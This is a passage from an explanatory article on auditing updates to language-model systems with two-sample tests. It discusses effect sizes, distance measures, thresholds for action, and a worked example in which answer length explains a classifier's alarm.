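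The scale of ω also depends on the choice of distance. When Rauba and colleagues used the energy distance, which is based on average differences between pairs of values, the doctor role had an ω of only 0.01 but a p-value below 0.001. All eight roles were significant with the energy distance, but only two were with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This contradicts their description of decisions about significance as consistent across distance measures. A rule such as "act when ω exceeds 0.25" is therefore meaningful only if the distance, the embedding and the sample size stay fixed.

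A non-significant result doesn't show that the change is small. When Rauba and colleagues compared models, GPT-2's answers did not differ significantly from GPT-4's, even though GPT-2 is a far weaker model from 2019.

A team can interpret an effect size by comparing it with those of changes it already understands. Rauba and colleagues distinguish control changes, which should not affect the answer, such as a different patient name, from target changes, which should, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. For system updates, the controls could be reruns of the baseline and past updates that everyone accepted, and the targets could be past faults or deliberate damage. The threshold for action should fall between the two groups. In the medical example, the groups overlapped badly. When the threshold was set so that 5% of control changes raised an alarm, the best-performing model, Mistral 7B, raised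 an alarm for 23% of target changes. Rauba and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the models, but an insensitive similarity score would produce the same result.

No general distance can measure how important a change is. Changing the quotation marks in every answer gives a total variation distance of 1, while adding dangerous advice to one answer in a thousand gives 0.001. Once the auditor knows what changed, it is better to measure that behaviour directly on new outputs. The outputs that revealed the change tend to exaggerate it, because a description of a change is more likely to pass the test when random variation makes the change look larger.

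Suppose the update causes the system to omit necessary safety warnings. In 2,000 fresh answers from each system, the baseline omits 4% and the monitored system 7%. The rise is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.4. If the team had decided beforehand to act on a rise of 1 point, it should act. If the limit was 5 points, the team can leave the system alone, and if the limit was 2, the team needs more data. The team can choose the limit by estimating how many warnings would be lost. If the system gives 100,000 such answers a day, each point adds 1,000 omitted warnings a day. The same limit can guide the tolerance used in continuous monitoring.

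### An alarm caused by answer length

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,128 of 2,000 held-out answers (56.4%), which is very strong evidence of a shift. Nearly all the answers with the highest scores are long, and those with the lowest are short. The auditor has already checked that both systems had the same length limit, so this isn't an artefact of how the answers were collected. To find out whether length explains the classifier's result, the auditor groups the answers by length and counts how many in each group the classifier labelled "monitored".

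| Length | Baseline answers | Flagged | Monitored answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 500 | 102 (20%) | 300 | 58 (19%) |
| 100 to 200 words | 300 | 149 (50%) | 300 | 153 (51%) |
| Over 200 words | 200 | 156 (78%) | 400 | 324 (81%) |

Overall, the classifier flags 40.7% of baseline answers and 53.5% of monitored ones. Among answers of similar length, it flags almost equal shares of the two groups. To test the small remaining differences, the auditor shuffles the labels only within each length band. If the scores carry no information beyond the band, the monitored system should have about 531 flagged answers, with a standard deviation of 9. It has 535, which gives a p-value of about 0.35.

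The difference in length explains the alarm but doesn't rule out another change, because a classifier that could succeed by using length may have learned little else. The auditor therefore retrains it on answers matched for length, with equal numbers from each system in every length band, and matches the held-out answers the same way. The held-out set then has 300 short, 300 medium and 200 long answers from each system, or 1,600 in all. If the new classifier gets 812 right, the p-value is about 0.27 and the auditor has found no further shift. The test would have had 80% power against a true accuracy of 53%, so a smaller shift remains possible. If the classifier instead gets 872 right, the p-value is about 0.0002, so something besides length has changed and the auditor should reread the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

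Matching discards 400 of the held-out answers. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* offers an alternative that weights answers by a density ratio. Here, each short baseline answer counts as 300/500 = 0.6 answers and each long one as 400/200 = 2. The weighted share of flagged baseline answers is then 52.2%, close to the monitored system's 53.5%. The same paper proves that no valid test of this kind can have useful power without assumptions. The auditor here assumes that answers within a length band are comparable, which is false if the monitored system's long answers are much longer than the baseline's.

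Narrower bands reduce this problem. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids bands by making some shuffles more likely than others, so that the shuffled labels keep their relationship with length. The auditor must first estimate that relationship, and a poor estimate can raise the false-alarm rate.

Matching on length can also create a difference in subject matter. If the update lengthened only the answers to simple questions, many of the monitored system's long answers would be to simple questions, but few of the baseline's would be. A classifier could then tell the two systems apart by recognising the type of question being answered. To prevent this, the auditor should collect several answers to each prompt from both systems and match them on length separately for each prompt.

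The change in length may matter even if nothing else is different, as it did when Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's final responses.
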